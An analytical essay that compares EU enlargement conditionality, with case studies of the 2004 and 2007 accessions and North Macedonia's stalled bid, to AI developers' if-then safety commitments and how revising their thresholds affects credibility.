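# Shifting thresholds and the credibility of conditional AI safety commitments

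## Conditional promises and what makes them believable

Conditionality means making a reward or a restraint depend on whether someone meets a stated condition. Lenders and aid donors use it, and the European Union has built its policy on new members around it. A country that wants to join must adopt the acquis, the body of EU law that negotiators divide into chapters, and satisfy political requirements on democracy and the rule of law. Since 2023, several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have made similar promises about their own conduct, saying they will add safeguards or stop if a model proves able to do some specified dangerous thing. In both fields, the party that writes the condition (the setter) often rewrites it after others have begun to rely on it. Scholars of EU enlargement have spent more than twenty years studying how this affects the party that has to meet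 the condition (the complier), while research on the AI promises is much newer.

Croatia is an example of the EU's kind of conditional promise. In the mid-2000s it wanted to start membership talks, which the EU made conditional on the arrest of Ante Gotovina, a general whom the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had charged with war crimes and later acquitted. Croatia cooperated with the tribunal even though pursuing a wartime commander was politically damaging at home. In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017) attribute this to how important and how close the EU's reward was.

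The AI counterpart is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, explained it for newcomers in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He gave the general form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with the developer delaying release or further development if the mitigations are not ready. In his main example, capability X is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggested that a model would meet this threshold if it gave someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months a better than 10 percent chance of success. The developer could then release the model only in a form that would reliably prevent even a determined user from extracting the advice. The developer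 must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it.

The idea has since spread. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define if-then commitments in nearly the same way, as protocols that trigger specific responses when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. They count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out each developer's thresholds, tests and safeguards.

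Croatia wanted to meet its condition. An AI developer is in an odder position because it wants the capability but not the burden that comes with it. In enlargement terms, the developer's condition is the safeguard, the reward is freedom to release the model or keep building, and the threat is a halt.

### The external incentives model

The leading account of when EU conditionality works is the external incentives model, which Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier first set out in *Governance by conditionality* (2004). It treats the EU and a candidate government as bargainers. The EU names a reward and the conditions for it, and the government accepts if it expects to gain more from the reward than it loses by meeting the conditions. If the government refuses or fails to meet them, the EU typically withholds the reward but adds no further punishment. Coalition partners, voters or interest groups can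 push a government into refusing a deal it would have gained from. Rival explanations hold that candidates come to believe in EU rules or copy them because they seem to work. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that these mattered mostly where the EU was not offering membership.

The first factor is the size and timing of the reward. Governments respond more to money and power than to praise, and more to full membership, which brings funds and votes, than to an association agreement. They also respond more to rewards that come soon. A government that faces elections in two years is reluctant to take politically difficult steps for a benefit that a successor may receive in fifteen.

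The next factor is determinacy, or how clearly a complier can tell what it has to do and how the setter will judge the result. Governments facing a vague condition procrastinate, do too little or do the wrong thing. The EU can help by writing specific conditions, giving regular feedback and making plain which conditions it will never waive. In AI, even a well-written condition can be hard to test. The ideal test of Karnofsky's threshold would be an experiment in which novices tried to build a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run it. Developers instead run easier tests, such as biology questions. If the model scores poorly, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability, but a good score is much harder to interpret.

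A conditional offer combines a promise and a threat. The promise is credible if the complier believes it will receive the reward once it has met the conditions, and the threat is credible if it believes it will not receive the reward otherwise. Bargaining power strengthens the threat. The Western Balkan countries took about 1.5 percent of EU exports in 2016 and supplied about one percent of its imports, while the EU accounted for almost three quarters of their trade. The EU needs these candidates so little that it can easily leave them outside, and they know this. But it also loses little by excluding a candidate that has met every condition, which weakens the promise.

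The trade-off also runs in the other direction. *Reform Without Transformation* (2025), an article on the Western Balkans, discusses Schimmelfennig's more recent work on enlargement for security reasons, which has gained ground since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When the EU wants a country to join because that would make the EU safer, the country has more reason to believe the promise of membership and less reason to fear that the EU will withhold it.

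Some factors strengthen both the promise and the threat. If the member states and EU institutions agree among themselves and apply the same conditions to every candidate over time, a country can expect to be rewarded if it complies and refused if it does not. It also helps if no other power offers something comparable on easier terms. A moving condition is a problem for the model because it undermines consistency, one of the few sources of credibility that does not require a trade-off between the promise and the threat.

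A further difficulty is that candidates have to reform before they are admitted. By the time membership is due, the EU already has much of what it wanted, such as a neighbour with working courts, and still faces the burdens of admitting a new member. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The setter can make a promise sincerely, but keeping it may no longer be in the setter's interest when the time comes. A candidate government that expects this will hold back on reform from the start.

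Fixing a date in advance can make a promise more believable, but it also weakens the threat of withholding the reward. Steunenberg and Dimitrova (2007), in *Compliance in the EU enlargement process*, modelled accession as a bargaining game and found that candidates have an incentive to defect once they know the final date, whereas cooperation tends to hold while the date is open. On their account, conditionality becomes much less effective when the EU sets the date.

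The last factor is how hard it is for a government to comply at home. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier distinguish between the loss of office or coalition partners, resistance from groups that can block a reform, and a lack of money or trained officials. Among the Central and Eastern European candidates, the fear of losing power mattered mainly for political conditions and hardly at all for the technical body of EU law. A ruling party can adopt food-safety rules without risk to itself, but it does take a risk when it makes prosecutors independent.

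Of all these factors, credibility has best explained who complied, and the main evidence for this comes from the enlargements of 2004 and 2007. But in the 2019 journal version of their reassessment, the authors concede that the model's conditions are highly abstract and must be specified for each setting before anyone can test them properly.

### A decision rule, with numbers

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier state the model in words. Its core fits on one line. A complier should go ahead if

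p × dᵗ × R > C

where p is the chance that the setter pays once the complier has done its part, d is a yearly discount factor (how much a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit now), t is the number of years to wait, R is the size of the reward and C is the cost of complying, in present value. Determinacy has no letter of its own. It works through the others, since a vague condition makes C hard to estimate and lowers p by leaving room for the setter to find fault.

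Suppose, for illustration, that a candidate values a reward at 100, has a 0.9 chance of receiving it after five years, uses an annual discount factor of 0.9, and would lose 40 by reforming. The expected value of the reward is 0.9 × 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 53. This is more than 40, so the candidate starts reforming.

Five years later, the candidate has spent the 40 and expects to collect. The setter now announces a new condition that will take three more years and cost another 10. The announcement also lowers the candidate's confidence, so p drops to 0.6. The candidate can't recover the 40, so it weighs only future costs and benefits. A second country, which has been watching and has not yet begun, faces the full eight years and a total cost of 50.

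| Who is deciding | Chance of payment | Years to wait | Expected value | Cost still to pay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate at the outset | 0.9 | 5 | about 53 | 40 | starts |
| Same candidate after the change | 0.6 | 3 | about 44 | 10 | continues |
| Onlooker after the change | 0.6 | 8 | about 26 | 50 | stays out |

A candidate that has already invested in reform is hard to deter, and would continue until its estimate of p fell below about 14 percent. The setter therefore faces the time-inconsistency problem again, because demanding a little more from this candidate seems harmless while it keeps complying. Doing so damages the setter's dealings with countries that have not started, but the damage is easy to miss because progress reports do not show reforms that governments never attempted.

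If the setter had only added 10 to the cost, the onlooker would still have started, because the reward would have been worth 53 against a cost of 50. The three-year delay alone would have lowered that value to about 39, just below the original cost of 40, and the loss of confidence alone would have lowered it to about 35. With all three changes, even guaranteed payment would not be enough, because 100 received in eight years is worth only 43 today and the cost is 50. A setter that has moved its target this far cannot persuade the onlooker to start with reassurance alone. It has to cut the cost, shorten the wait or enlarge the reward.

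The rule leaves out two things. The first is that the threat to withhold the reward may not be fully credible. If there is some chance q that the setter will grant the reward even if the complier does nothing, complying raises the complier's chance of getting it by only p − q, which should replace p in the inequality. Doubt about the threat therefore weakens the incentive to comply, just as doubt about the promise does. If the original candidate thinks it has a 0.3 chance of getting in without reforming, its incentive falls from 53 to 35 and it does not reform.

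The other omission is that some compliers already want to do what the condition requires. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier originally assumed that conditions always impose a cost on the government, but later accepted that a government may welcome EU pressure as help getting its own reforms past domestic opponents. For such a government, C is small, perhaps negative, and fluctuations in p matter much less.

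### How a target moves

The complaint about moving conditions predates the European Union's eastern enlargements. *Enlargement of the European Union*, subtitled "a Regatta with Moving Goal Posts?", appeared in the European Journal of Law Reform in 2001, three years before the first eastern countries joined.

A party that makes a conditional promise can change its terms in several ways. It can raise a condition, for instance by demanding convictions in corruption cases where it used to accept a new anti-corruption law. It can lower the condition by going back to accepting the law. It can add a condition, such as asking a country that has been reforming its courts to settle a border dispute as well. It can change the wording, so that "will halt" becomes "may halt". It can also leave the text alone but postpone the date on which a reward falls due or a duty begins.

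Raising or adding thresholds increases C, and postponing a reward increases t. Any of these changes can also lower p, because compliers read them as evidence of how the setter will behave next time. Lowering a threshold relieves the current complier, but everyone else learns that waiting would have been easier than complying. In the AI case, it can also remove protection from people who were never party to the bargain.

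Here, a condition is "raised" when it requires more of the party that has to comply, as when the EU asks for more, and "lowered" when it requires less. An AI developer that raises its capability threshold therefore lowers the condition, because its safeguards then start only with a more dangerous model.

Clarifying a vague condition is different from all of these, at least in principle. It tells the complier what the setter meant without changing what would count as success, and it should help because it raises determinacy. But setters tend to describe every change as a clarification. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers a workable way to tell clarifications from changes of substance, designed for comparing successive versions of AI safety frameworks. Zhu traces each commitment from one version to the next and records whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added it,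 or moved it to a companion document or non-binding section. A change counts as material if it alters at least one of six things: the scope of the commitment, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Any other change counts as wording. For instance, dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, because the list fixes what the commitment covers, while dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" is not.

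A revision can make conditions both clearer and more demanding. After the 2004 and 2007 enlargements, the EU reworked its conditions on courts, rights and policing for later candidates. It introduced specific benchmarks for opening negotiations on a chapter, for the interim stage and for closing. It also now opens the two chapters on these subjects at the start of the talks and keeps them open until the end. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier judge that the conditions became more demanding and, in part, more determinate. In their model, the added clarity should help compliance and the added demands should hurt it, so the effect of each on credibility needs to be assessed separately.

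Zhu's test also has a limit that no codebook can remove. If the old wording was vague, the parties trying to comply will have acted on different readings. When the party that set the condition later settles on a stricter reading, it raises the condition for anyone who relied on a more lenient one.

### Who sets the condition and who has to meet it

In enlargement, the EU sets the conditions, judges whether the candidate has met them, and grants the reward. The candidate is weaker, but it is a separate party with its own view of whether it has complied, and it can complain loudly if it thinks the EU has cheated. The EU does not really act as one party, since enlargement decisions need unanimity and any member state can block a step, which adds to the candidate's doubts about p.

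Under a voluntary AI safety framework, the same company writes the threshold, builds the model, runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and bears the consequences if it has. This gives the company an incentive to find that the model has not crossed it. Bengio and colleagues note that there are no standardised external audits of whether developers keep to their frameworks. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from February 2026, he describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because under the old policy the opposite finding would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. He adds that he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic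 gave this incentive as one of its reasons for changing the policy.

When a company both sets a condition and has to comply with it, no separate party is waiting for a reward, so it is less clear whose belief matters. The audience consists of governments deciding whether to legislate, rival developers deciding whether to show similar restraint, employees and the public, and they have to believe a threat that the company has made against itself. Karnofsky's 2024 paper already cautioned that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. It suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for when a developer outside the arrangement was close to building more capable models. Such a provision, called a competitor clause, makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do, so the company's condition can change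 without anyone editing the text.

The third arrangement, between a regulator and a company, separates the two roles less fully than enlargement does, because the new laws rely heavily on conditions that the companies write. A public body makes the rule and can punish a breach, and a company that dislikes the terms cannot easily decline them without leaving the market. But under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Zhu describes it, signatories must maintain a safety framework and send each update to the AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and, if they change it materially, to publish the new text with a justification within thirty days. The conditions can therefore change when the legislator amends the law or when the company amends the framework that the law relies on.

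## The 2004 and 2007 enlargements: a promise that was believed

At a summit in Copenhagen, the leaders of the European Union's member states agreed that the associated countries of Central and Eastern Europe "shall become members" if they wanted to (European Council, 1993). A candidate needed stable institutions that guaranteed democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needed a market economy that could withstand competition inside the Union, and it had to be able to take on the obligations of membership. The leaders also called the Union's capacity to absorb new members, which candidates could not control, "an important consideration".

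The promise was not very credible at first. In the mid-1990s a senior Commission official told the *Financial Times* that the EU's seriousness about enlargement "simply does not exist" (Böhmelt and Freyburg, 2017, *Forecasting candidate states' compliance with EU accession rules, 2017–2050*). Talks opened on 31 March 1998 with Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, the EU told them at the outset that they would have to accept its body of law, the acquis, in full. Six more countries began talks in 2000. Negotiators went through the acquis chapter by chapter, and every year the Commission published a report on what each candidate had done and where it had to do more. Ten countries joined on 1 May 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed on 1 January 2007.

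Schimmelfennig and Scholtz explain why candidates came to believe the EU. Accession talks are long and expensive, and the EU loses what it has invested if it abandons them. When they wrote in 2007, it had not broken off any talks since Charles de Gaulle vetoed British membership in 1963. In 1997 the EU decided to open talks with only some of the candidates, which showed the others that it meant to enlarge but would leave laggards behind.

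### Democracy and the offer of membership

Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008), in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood*, followed 36 countries to the east and south of the EU from 1988 to 2004. Many of them never received an offer of membership, which allows a comparison with those that did. For each country and year, Schimmelfennig and Scholtz graded the size of the EU's offer (nothing tangible, a partnership, an association agreement or membership) and its credibility. They then looked at the country's political-rights rating four years later, to leave time for an election. Freedom House, an American organisation, publishes these ratings every year. They controlled for income, life expectancy, trade with the EU and the share of neighbouring countries that were democracies.

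Countries with a credible offer of membership did much better. In the 2007 conference version of the study, which has 388 observations, their estimated score on a seven-point scale was 3.24 points higher than that of countries with no tangible offer. Some of that gap must come from lasting differences between countries like Slovenia and Syria that the controls don't capture. When Schimmelfennig and Scholtz compared each country only with itself over time, the estimated gain fell to 1.22 points, which is still substantial. Offers that fell short of a credible association agreement had no consistent effect. *Coming Together or Drifting Apart?* (Börzel and Schimmelfennig, 2016) likewise found a robust effect where the EU offered membership and no systematic effect where it did not.

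The effect of credibility is harder to judge among countries that were offered membership. Those with a less credible offer scored 3.09 points above countries with no offer, almost as high as those with a credible one. In the comparison of each country with itself, the figures were 1.08 for a less credible offer and 1.22 for a credible one. Credibility made more difference when Schimmelfennig and Scholtz used ratings of civil liberties instead of political rights, and only the credible offer then kept a statistically significant effect.

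Schimmelfennig and Scholtz's design probably understates the role of credibility. They treat the offer to the Baltic states, Bulgaria and Romania as doubtful from 1993 and credible from 1997. Because of the four-year lag, they match the doubtful years with democracy ratings from 1997 to 2000, when the offer had become credible. Their study is strong evidence that an offer of membership works, but much weaker evidence on what happens when a candidate doubts the offer.

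### Compliance before and after the EU sets a date

Studies of compliance with EU law come closer to that question because they can follow a candidate from year to year as membership gets nearer. Böhmelt and Freyburg (2013), in *The temporal dimension of the credibility of EU conditionality*, did this for 16 candidates from 1998 to 2009. They used the Commission's yearly reports to score each country's compliance with EU law in each policy area as 0 (none), 1 (partial), 2 (almost full) or 3 (full). They then averaged the scores across policy areas and took the logarithm. They measured credibility by the stage a country had reached in the accession process, on a scale that rises in steps of 0.25 from 0 (not yet an official candidate) to 1 (the end of the process).

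*The Temporal Dimension* found that compliance rose as membership became more likely, then fell at or shortly before accession. The highest log-transformed score in its web appendix is 0.80, or an average of about 2.2 out of 3. The EU therefore admitted countries whose compliance its own Commission rated at best a little above "almost full".

The downturn fits Steunenberg and Dimitrova's bargaining game. They compared the number of conditions in the yearly reports with the number that each candidate had fulfilled, and found support for the game. Once the EU had set the date, it accepted whatever state of reform the candidate had reached. But the evidence for this final period is thin, because the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2002) confirmed the date of 1 May 2004 in December 2002, and the Commission stopped reporting on the ten countries after 2003. That leaves one yearly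 report per country that could show a decline.

The EU tried to keep candidates working by dividing the process into stages, each with its own conditions, so that nobody could be sure of the final date. It went further with Bulgaria and Romania, adding conditions for opening talks and reserving the right to postpone membership even after both sides had agreed the accession treaty. Gateva, in *Post-Accession Conditionality*, calls these safeguards unprecedented. The EU never used the postponement clause, and both countries joined on schedule. The Commission kept monitoring them after they joined, but progress was slow.

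Ugur (2010) argues that open-ended talks, with no date set for accession, lead the candidate to reform too little and the EU to offer a poor prospect of membership. This seems to directly contradict Steunenberg and Dimitrova.

But the kind of doubt differs in each case. Candidates in the 2004 round did not know when they would join, but they could be fairly sure that they would. Under the framework that Ugur studied, introduced after 2004, the EU guaranteed neither the timing nor the form of membership. In the decision rule above, uncertainty about the date affects only t, while uncertainty about membership itself lowers p.

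### Signals from Germany, France and the United Kingdom

A candidate's official stage changes only every few years, and in between its government looks for other signs of what the EU will do. Freyburg and Richter argue that these include statements by individual member states, which can undercut the official line. While the Commission was negotiating with Turkey, for example, Angela Merkel repeatedly called for a "privileged partnership" instead of membership, and Nicolas Sarkozy blocked chapters of the talks.

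In *Taking Signals Seriously*, Baysan tested whether such signals matter, using an extended version of Böhmelt and Freyburg's data. Baysan measured the signals by taking German, French and British parties' positions on EU expansion from their manifestos, weighting them by vote share, and combining the three countries into a yearly score. In the best-fitting model, the coefficient is 0.490 for the official stage and 0.0435 for the signals, both significant at the 0.1 percent level.

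The coefficients exaggerate the gap between stage and signals because the two are measured on different scales. Stage runs from 0 to 1, and moving from one end to the other is associated with about 63 percent higher compliance. Signals run from 2.6 to 6.4, and moving from the coolest year to the warmest is associated with about 18 percent higher compliance, slightly more than the 13 percent associated with a single quarter-point step in the official process. Public opinion in the EU and the attitude of the country holding the rotating presidency had no significant effect.

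The measure of signals is crude, however, because it gives every candidate the same score in a given year. The data can therefore contain at most twelve different values, and a party that welcomed Poland but opposed Turkey is recorded as having the same position on both. The result suggests that the general mood in the large member states mattered, but it can't show how the Turkish government reacted to Merkel.

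Baysan also reports that compliance was 38 percent lower after 2004, and links this to "enlargement fatigue" in the EU. But in the model, the drop shrinks as public support for membership rises in the candidate country, so the 38 percent figure applies only where nobody supports joining. At 60 percent support, the drop is about 22 percent. The ten countries that joined in 2004 had also left the sample by then, so some of the drop may reflect which countries remained.

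### Problems with the compliance scores

The Commission helps set the conditions and judges whether candidates have met them. Böhmelt and Freyburg, Baysan, and Steunenberg and Dimitrova all took their data from its reports. Böhmelt and Freyburg acknowledge that the Commission may become less critical as accession approaches, because holding up the process would do political damage. Such leniency would inflate the rise in compliance, but it would tend to hide the fall at the end rather than explain it. The study of democracy avoids this problem because its data come from Freedom House, which has no part in enlargement, but it covers only political conditions.

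A more serious difficulty is that the EU moves countries forward because they comply. Countries may therefore score high at late stages because complying got them there, rather than because the promise of membership had become more believable. Böhmelt and Freyburg re-estimated their results with a method that allows for both, and found that influence ran in both directions and that the rise and fall in compliance remained. Even so, in Baysan's data a model containing only the accession stage and the calendar year accounts for 84 percent of the variation, against 89 percent for the best-fitting model. Candidates both advanced and adopted more law over time, and with only sixteen countries it is hard to separate the effect of the promise from the accumulation of work.

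Credibility has an effect on compliance whether or not the model includes bureaucratic capacity. Competent civil servants may also have helped candidates comply, but the estimates of that effect are unstable. Hille and Knill, who studied 13 candidates between 1999 and 2003, concluded that a working bureaucracy was a crucial precondition, though Baysan points out that they had no measure of credibility. Baysan included both and found that both had significant effects. Böhmelt and Freyburg, with largely the same countries and years, found that stronger bureaucracies went with lower compliance. However, their measure of bureaucratic strength overlaps so heavily with their other variables, including income, that a regression can hardly isolate its effect.

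It is also unclear how well the scores measure practice. Baysan treats them as a measure of formal adoption, meaning laws on the books. Böhmelt and Freyburg, who built the original dataset, say the Commission's reports also cover practical application. A parliament can quickly pass a directive's text into national law, and an outside assessor can check that much more easily than what labour inspectors do afterwards.

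### After the reward

Once the ten countries had joined, the EU could no longer threaten to keep them out. It could still take a member to court, but even the heaviest penalty was far milder than exclusion. The external incentives model therefore implies that compliance should have worsened.

That did not happen with single-market law. *Compliance after Conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2016) counted the Commission's formal infringement decisions from 2005 to 2010 and found that most of the new members did better than virtually all the old ones. Even Poland and the Czech Republic, the weakest of the ten, did better than the old members' average. *Larger and more law abiding?* (Börzel and Sedelmeier 2017) compared four rounds of enlargement and found that only the southern one, which brought in Greece, Spain and Portugal in the 1980s, substantially increased violations. The eastern countries were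 poorer than the southern ones and had similarly weak administrations, but they had gone through years of conditionality before joining.

Börzel and Sedelmeier checked several less flattering explanations for the new members' good compliance record. The Commission may have been lenient with newcomers, but in earlier enlargements the compliance pattern of the first ten years mostly continued afterwards. Temporary exemptions from EU law were too few to explain the record. The most damaging possibility was that the new members had copied EU rules into national law and then ignored them. Falkner and colleagues had found such "dead letters" in social policy, including equal treatment at work. But a later comparison of 24 directives in four policy areas found that the gap between law and practice was no wider in the new members than in the old, except in social policy. Infringement figures can't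 settle whether the rules were followed in practice, because the Commission often learns of violations only when citizens or companies complain.

Their evidence that conditionality produced the good record is weaker than their evidence for the record itself. They measured violations in three ways and ran two versions of the analysis for each. The effect of having gone through conditionality was significant in both versions for one measure, in one version for another, and in neither for the third. They also concede that the test cannot distinguish the effect of conditionality from that of anything else unique to the eastern round.

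Sedelmeier proposes two ways in which conditionality before accession could have had a lasting effect. Candidates had built specialised offices to push large amounts of EU law through quickly, and many of these offices survived accession. Years of inspection had also taught their politicians to associate compliance with being a good member. Among the ten new members, he found that the good compliers were small states with pro-European governments and either strong EU-coordination offices or few domestic actors able to block reform. In the old members, a government's attitude to the EU made no difference to compliance. The importance of attitudes in the new members fits better with an account in which governments come to accept EU rules as proper than with one based on incentives alone. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier call the new members' record puzzling for their own model.

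Governments in Hungary from 2010 and in Poland from 2015 concentrated power and weakened democratic checks on it, and the EU could not make them reverse course, as the model predicts. Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the EU to suspend a member's rights for serious and persistent breaches, but all the other member states must first agree that such a breach exists. Suspension was a large threat, but hardly anyone believed the EU would carry it out. Complying would also have weakened these governments' hold on power. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier reached this conclusion in 2017, before the EU adopted a regulation in 2020 that lets it withhold budget money over breaches of the rule of law.

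The Commission achieved more where it could act without the member states' unanimous consent. It can bring a case before the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Poland ignored political criticism of its treatment of Supreme Court judges but agreed to reinstate them after the court issued an interim order in 2018, as LSE's *Why the EU should open accession negotiations with Albania and North Macedonia* (2019) recounts. Hungary also gave way when the Commission challenged a lower retirement age that had forced judges out, but it complied with EU law by compensating the judges instead of reinstating them.

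## North Macedonia and Kosovo: conditions met, reward withheld

Macedonia applied to join the EU on 22 March 2004, less than six weeks before ten new members joined. The member states made it a candidate in December 2005. Twenty-one years later it has not opened any negotiating chapters, although the Commission began recommending talks in 2009. The European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on North Macedonia* (2026), a resolution on the country's progress, calls it one of the longest-waiting candidates.

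### Three vetoes

Greece cast the first veto because it has a northern region called Macedonia and objected to a neighbouring state using the same name. *North Macedonia's EU integration*, from the Spanish institute of European studies CEU IDEE, recounts that the country had therefore joined the UN as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", and that the dispute later damaged its bids for NATO and the EU. When the Commission recommended opening accession talks in 2009, Greece vetoed them and went on blocking them for nine years.

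The 1993 criteria do not cover a candidate's name. The EU does expect good neighbourly relations from Western Balkan countries, and Greece could present its demand in those terms. But Greece was a party to the dispute and also had a vote on whether it had been resolved.

In June 2018 the two governments signed the Prespa Agreement, under which the country would become North Macedonia and Greece would drop its objection. The parliament in Skopje amended the constitution in January 2019. The change brought North Macedonia one reward, NATO membership, in March 2020.

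In October 2019 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, withheld the EU's reward by refusing to let North Macedonia's accession talks begin. He argued that the accession procedure needed reform and that the EU should fix its own problems before admitting anyone else. The 1993 text partly supports his position, because it mentions the Union's capacity to absorb new members. But North Macedonia could not have met his objection through any reform of its own.

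France relented after the EU revised its accession method in early 2020, and in March the member states agreed to open talks. They set no starting date, although they had set one for Croatia, Serbia and Montenegro, according to a brief for TEPSA, a network of European research institutes.

By then Bulgaria had set out its own terms in a "framework position", adopted in October 2019, that threatened to block the talks, according to the encyclopedia article *Accession of North Macedonia to the European Union*. It blocked them in November 2020. The dispute is over Macedonian national identity and language, which the 1993 criteria do not address. Slobodna Bosna's *U USTAVU IMAJU BOŠNJAKE, SRBE I ALBANCE, ALI TO NIJE DOVOLJNO* (2026) explains that Bulgaria was the first state to recognise Macedonian independence, in 1992, but has never recognised a separate Macedonian nation or language. Official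 Bulgarian historiography treats both as largely a creation of Tito's Yugoslavia after 1944.

### The 2022 terms

France, which held the Council presidency in early 2022, brokered a way around Bulgaria's veto. The EU held a first conference with North Macedonia on 19 July 2022, and the Commission finished comparing the country's laws with EU law in December 2023. But according to MIA (2025), the country's state news agency, the member states would open the first cluster of chapters, on the rule of law and democratic institutions, only after North Macedonia had amended its constitution.

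The amendment would add Bulgarians to the peoples named in the constitution's preamble, who include Albanians, Turks, Vlachs, Serbs, Roma and Bosniaks. About 3,500 people declared themselves Bulgarian in the last census. According to Slobodna Bosna, Sofia sees the amendment as correcting a historical injustice, while Skopje sees it as an opening for further demands about textbooks, monuments and historical figures.

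This condition is easier to defend as part of the original bargain than the earlier ones, because the 1993 criteria include the protection of minorities. Still, the Commission had for years recommended opening talks without requiring it. The 2022 terms also made Bulgaria's demand a condition of the EU as a whole, so North Macedonia could no longer hope that the other members would persuade Bulgaria to drop it.

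### The position in late 2026

The Social Democrats, who had changed the country's name and accepted the 2022 terms, lost the May 2024 parliamentary election to VMRO-DPMNE, a nationalist conservative party. The new government refuses to pass the amendment without a guarantee that this will be the last demand, a former foreign minister writes in European Western Balkans' *North Macedonia EC Report 2025* (2025).

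The EU has given North Macedonia a partial assurance. The Council has said that once the constitutional amendment passes, it will hold the next conference "without further delay or additional political decisions". The European Parliament wants the member states to go further and say publicly and unequivocally that they will then move to the next phase. But neither statement would stop Bulgaria from objecting later.

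In September 2026 Prime Minister Hristijan Mickoski said he was ready to change the constitution but would apply the change only after every member state had ratified the accession treaty, according to DTT-NET's *North Macedonia’s PM ready to change Constitution imposed by Bulgaria* (2026). His proposal is a sensible response to the time-inconsistency problem, since North Macedonia's concession would apply only once the EU had committed to membership. It is less attractive to Bulgaria, which would have to let North Macedonia proceed through years of negotiation in return for a clause that a later parliament might repeal before it took effect.

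Commission President Ursula von der Leyen visited Skopje in October and asked for "one key step", according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges North Macedonia to take pivotal step for membership talks* (2026). That month the dispute shifted to an action plan on minority rights. Mickoski said that one member state would not accept the plan and that all 27 had to accept it before work on the amendment could begin, Republika English's *The importance of the minority rights action plan* (2026) reports. The two foreign ministers met in Sofia and agreed to keep talking, though their positions remained far apart. In 24 Orë's *Siljanovska-Davkova* (2026), President Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova said that Sofia had replied by the start of December and described sending the plan to Sofia as a gesture of trust.

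In its November 2026 report the Commission found that North Macedonia had not tried to adopt the amendment. Enlargement commissioner Marta Kos said the country was better prepared but "the handbrake on its accession negotiations is still on", according to SkopjeDiem's *EC Progress Report* (2026). The New Union Post's *2026 Enlargement Package is one of the most ambitious ever* (2026) reports that the Commission also proposed accession roadmaps for Albania, Montenegro, Moldova and Ukraine. Moldova and Ukraine applied in 2022, eighteen years after Macedonia.

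### What a veto does to a promise

Suppose each of the 27 member states has a 1 percent chance of objecting at any given step. The chance that none objects is 0.99²⁷, or about 76 percent. A candidate that needs a separate vote to open each of six clusters would get through all six without an objection only about 20 percent of the time.

The calculation is crude because objections are not independent, and a country without a quarrelsome neighbour faces better odds. Most vetoes also end eventually, so their main effect is to delay the reward (increasing t in the decision rule above). But with the yearly discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a reward 21 years away is worth about 11 percent of the same reward today.

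*Is EU enlargement merit-based or politically driven?* (2026), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, recommends replacing unanimity with qualified majority voting. The European Parliament favours doing so for the intermediate steps. A single neighbour could then no longer block the opening of talks on, say, food safety. Under the EU treaty, every member state would still have to ratify the accession, so a determined neighbour could wait and veto it then, although it might find it harder to hold out alone against a country that had completed everything else.

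### Was North Macedonia ready?

In 2017 Böhmelt and Freyburg tried to forecast when five countries would be able to comply with EU law as well as the 2004 entrants had. They used the compliance scores described in the previous section. From predictors with published projections up to 2050, they chose the share of young people in the population, secondary education among young men, and infant mortality. They also included a time trend and fixed terms for each country and enlargement round. Their benchmark was the 2004 entrants' average log-transformed score of 0.733, which corresponds to about 2.1 out of 3.

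Böhmelt and Freyburg forecast that only Macedonia was likely to be able to comply with the EU's membership conditions by 2023. They expected Serbia to reach that point in 2035 and Turkey in 2036, with Albania and Bosnia-Herzegovina still falling short in 2050. They stressed that they were forecasting the ability to comply, not willingness or dates of entry.

The ranking of countries deserves more trust than the predicted years. Albania's forecast for 2050 was 0.722, which misses the benchmark by about 0.02 points on the original three-point scale. When Böhmelt and Freyburg tested the model on data they had not used to build it, its typical error was only about 3 percent smaller than that from assuming each country's score would stay the same as the year before. That assumption is hard to beat when scores move slowly, but such a small improvement gives little reason to rely on a date two or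 three decades away. The model's term for each country also carries its past record forward, so Macedonia's good forecast partly reflects what it had already done by 2016, seven years into the Greek veto.

They also assumed that, despite the vetoes, EU enlargement would continue at roughly its historical pace and become harder to reverse as it went on. The forecast for Macedonia was about the country's capacity, but later events have mostly tested the assumption about the EU.

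More recent scores are similar. In *Progress made by EU candidate countries on accession-related reforms*, Dabrowski and Louro (2026) converted the Commission's yearly verdicts on eight candidates into scores from 0 (early stage of preparation) to 100 (well advanced). They found that negotiations broadly follow reform, but gave North Macedonia as an example of a country with good scores and stalled talks. CEP, a think tank in Belgrade, separately converted the Commission's reports into scores in *The staged accession model in practice* (2023) and placed North Macedonia almost level with the frontrunners.

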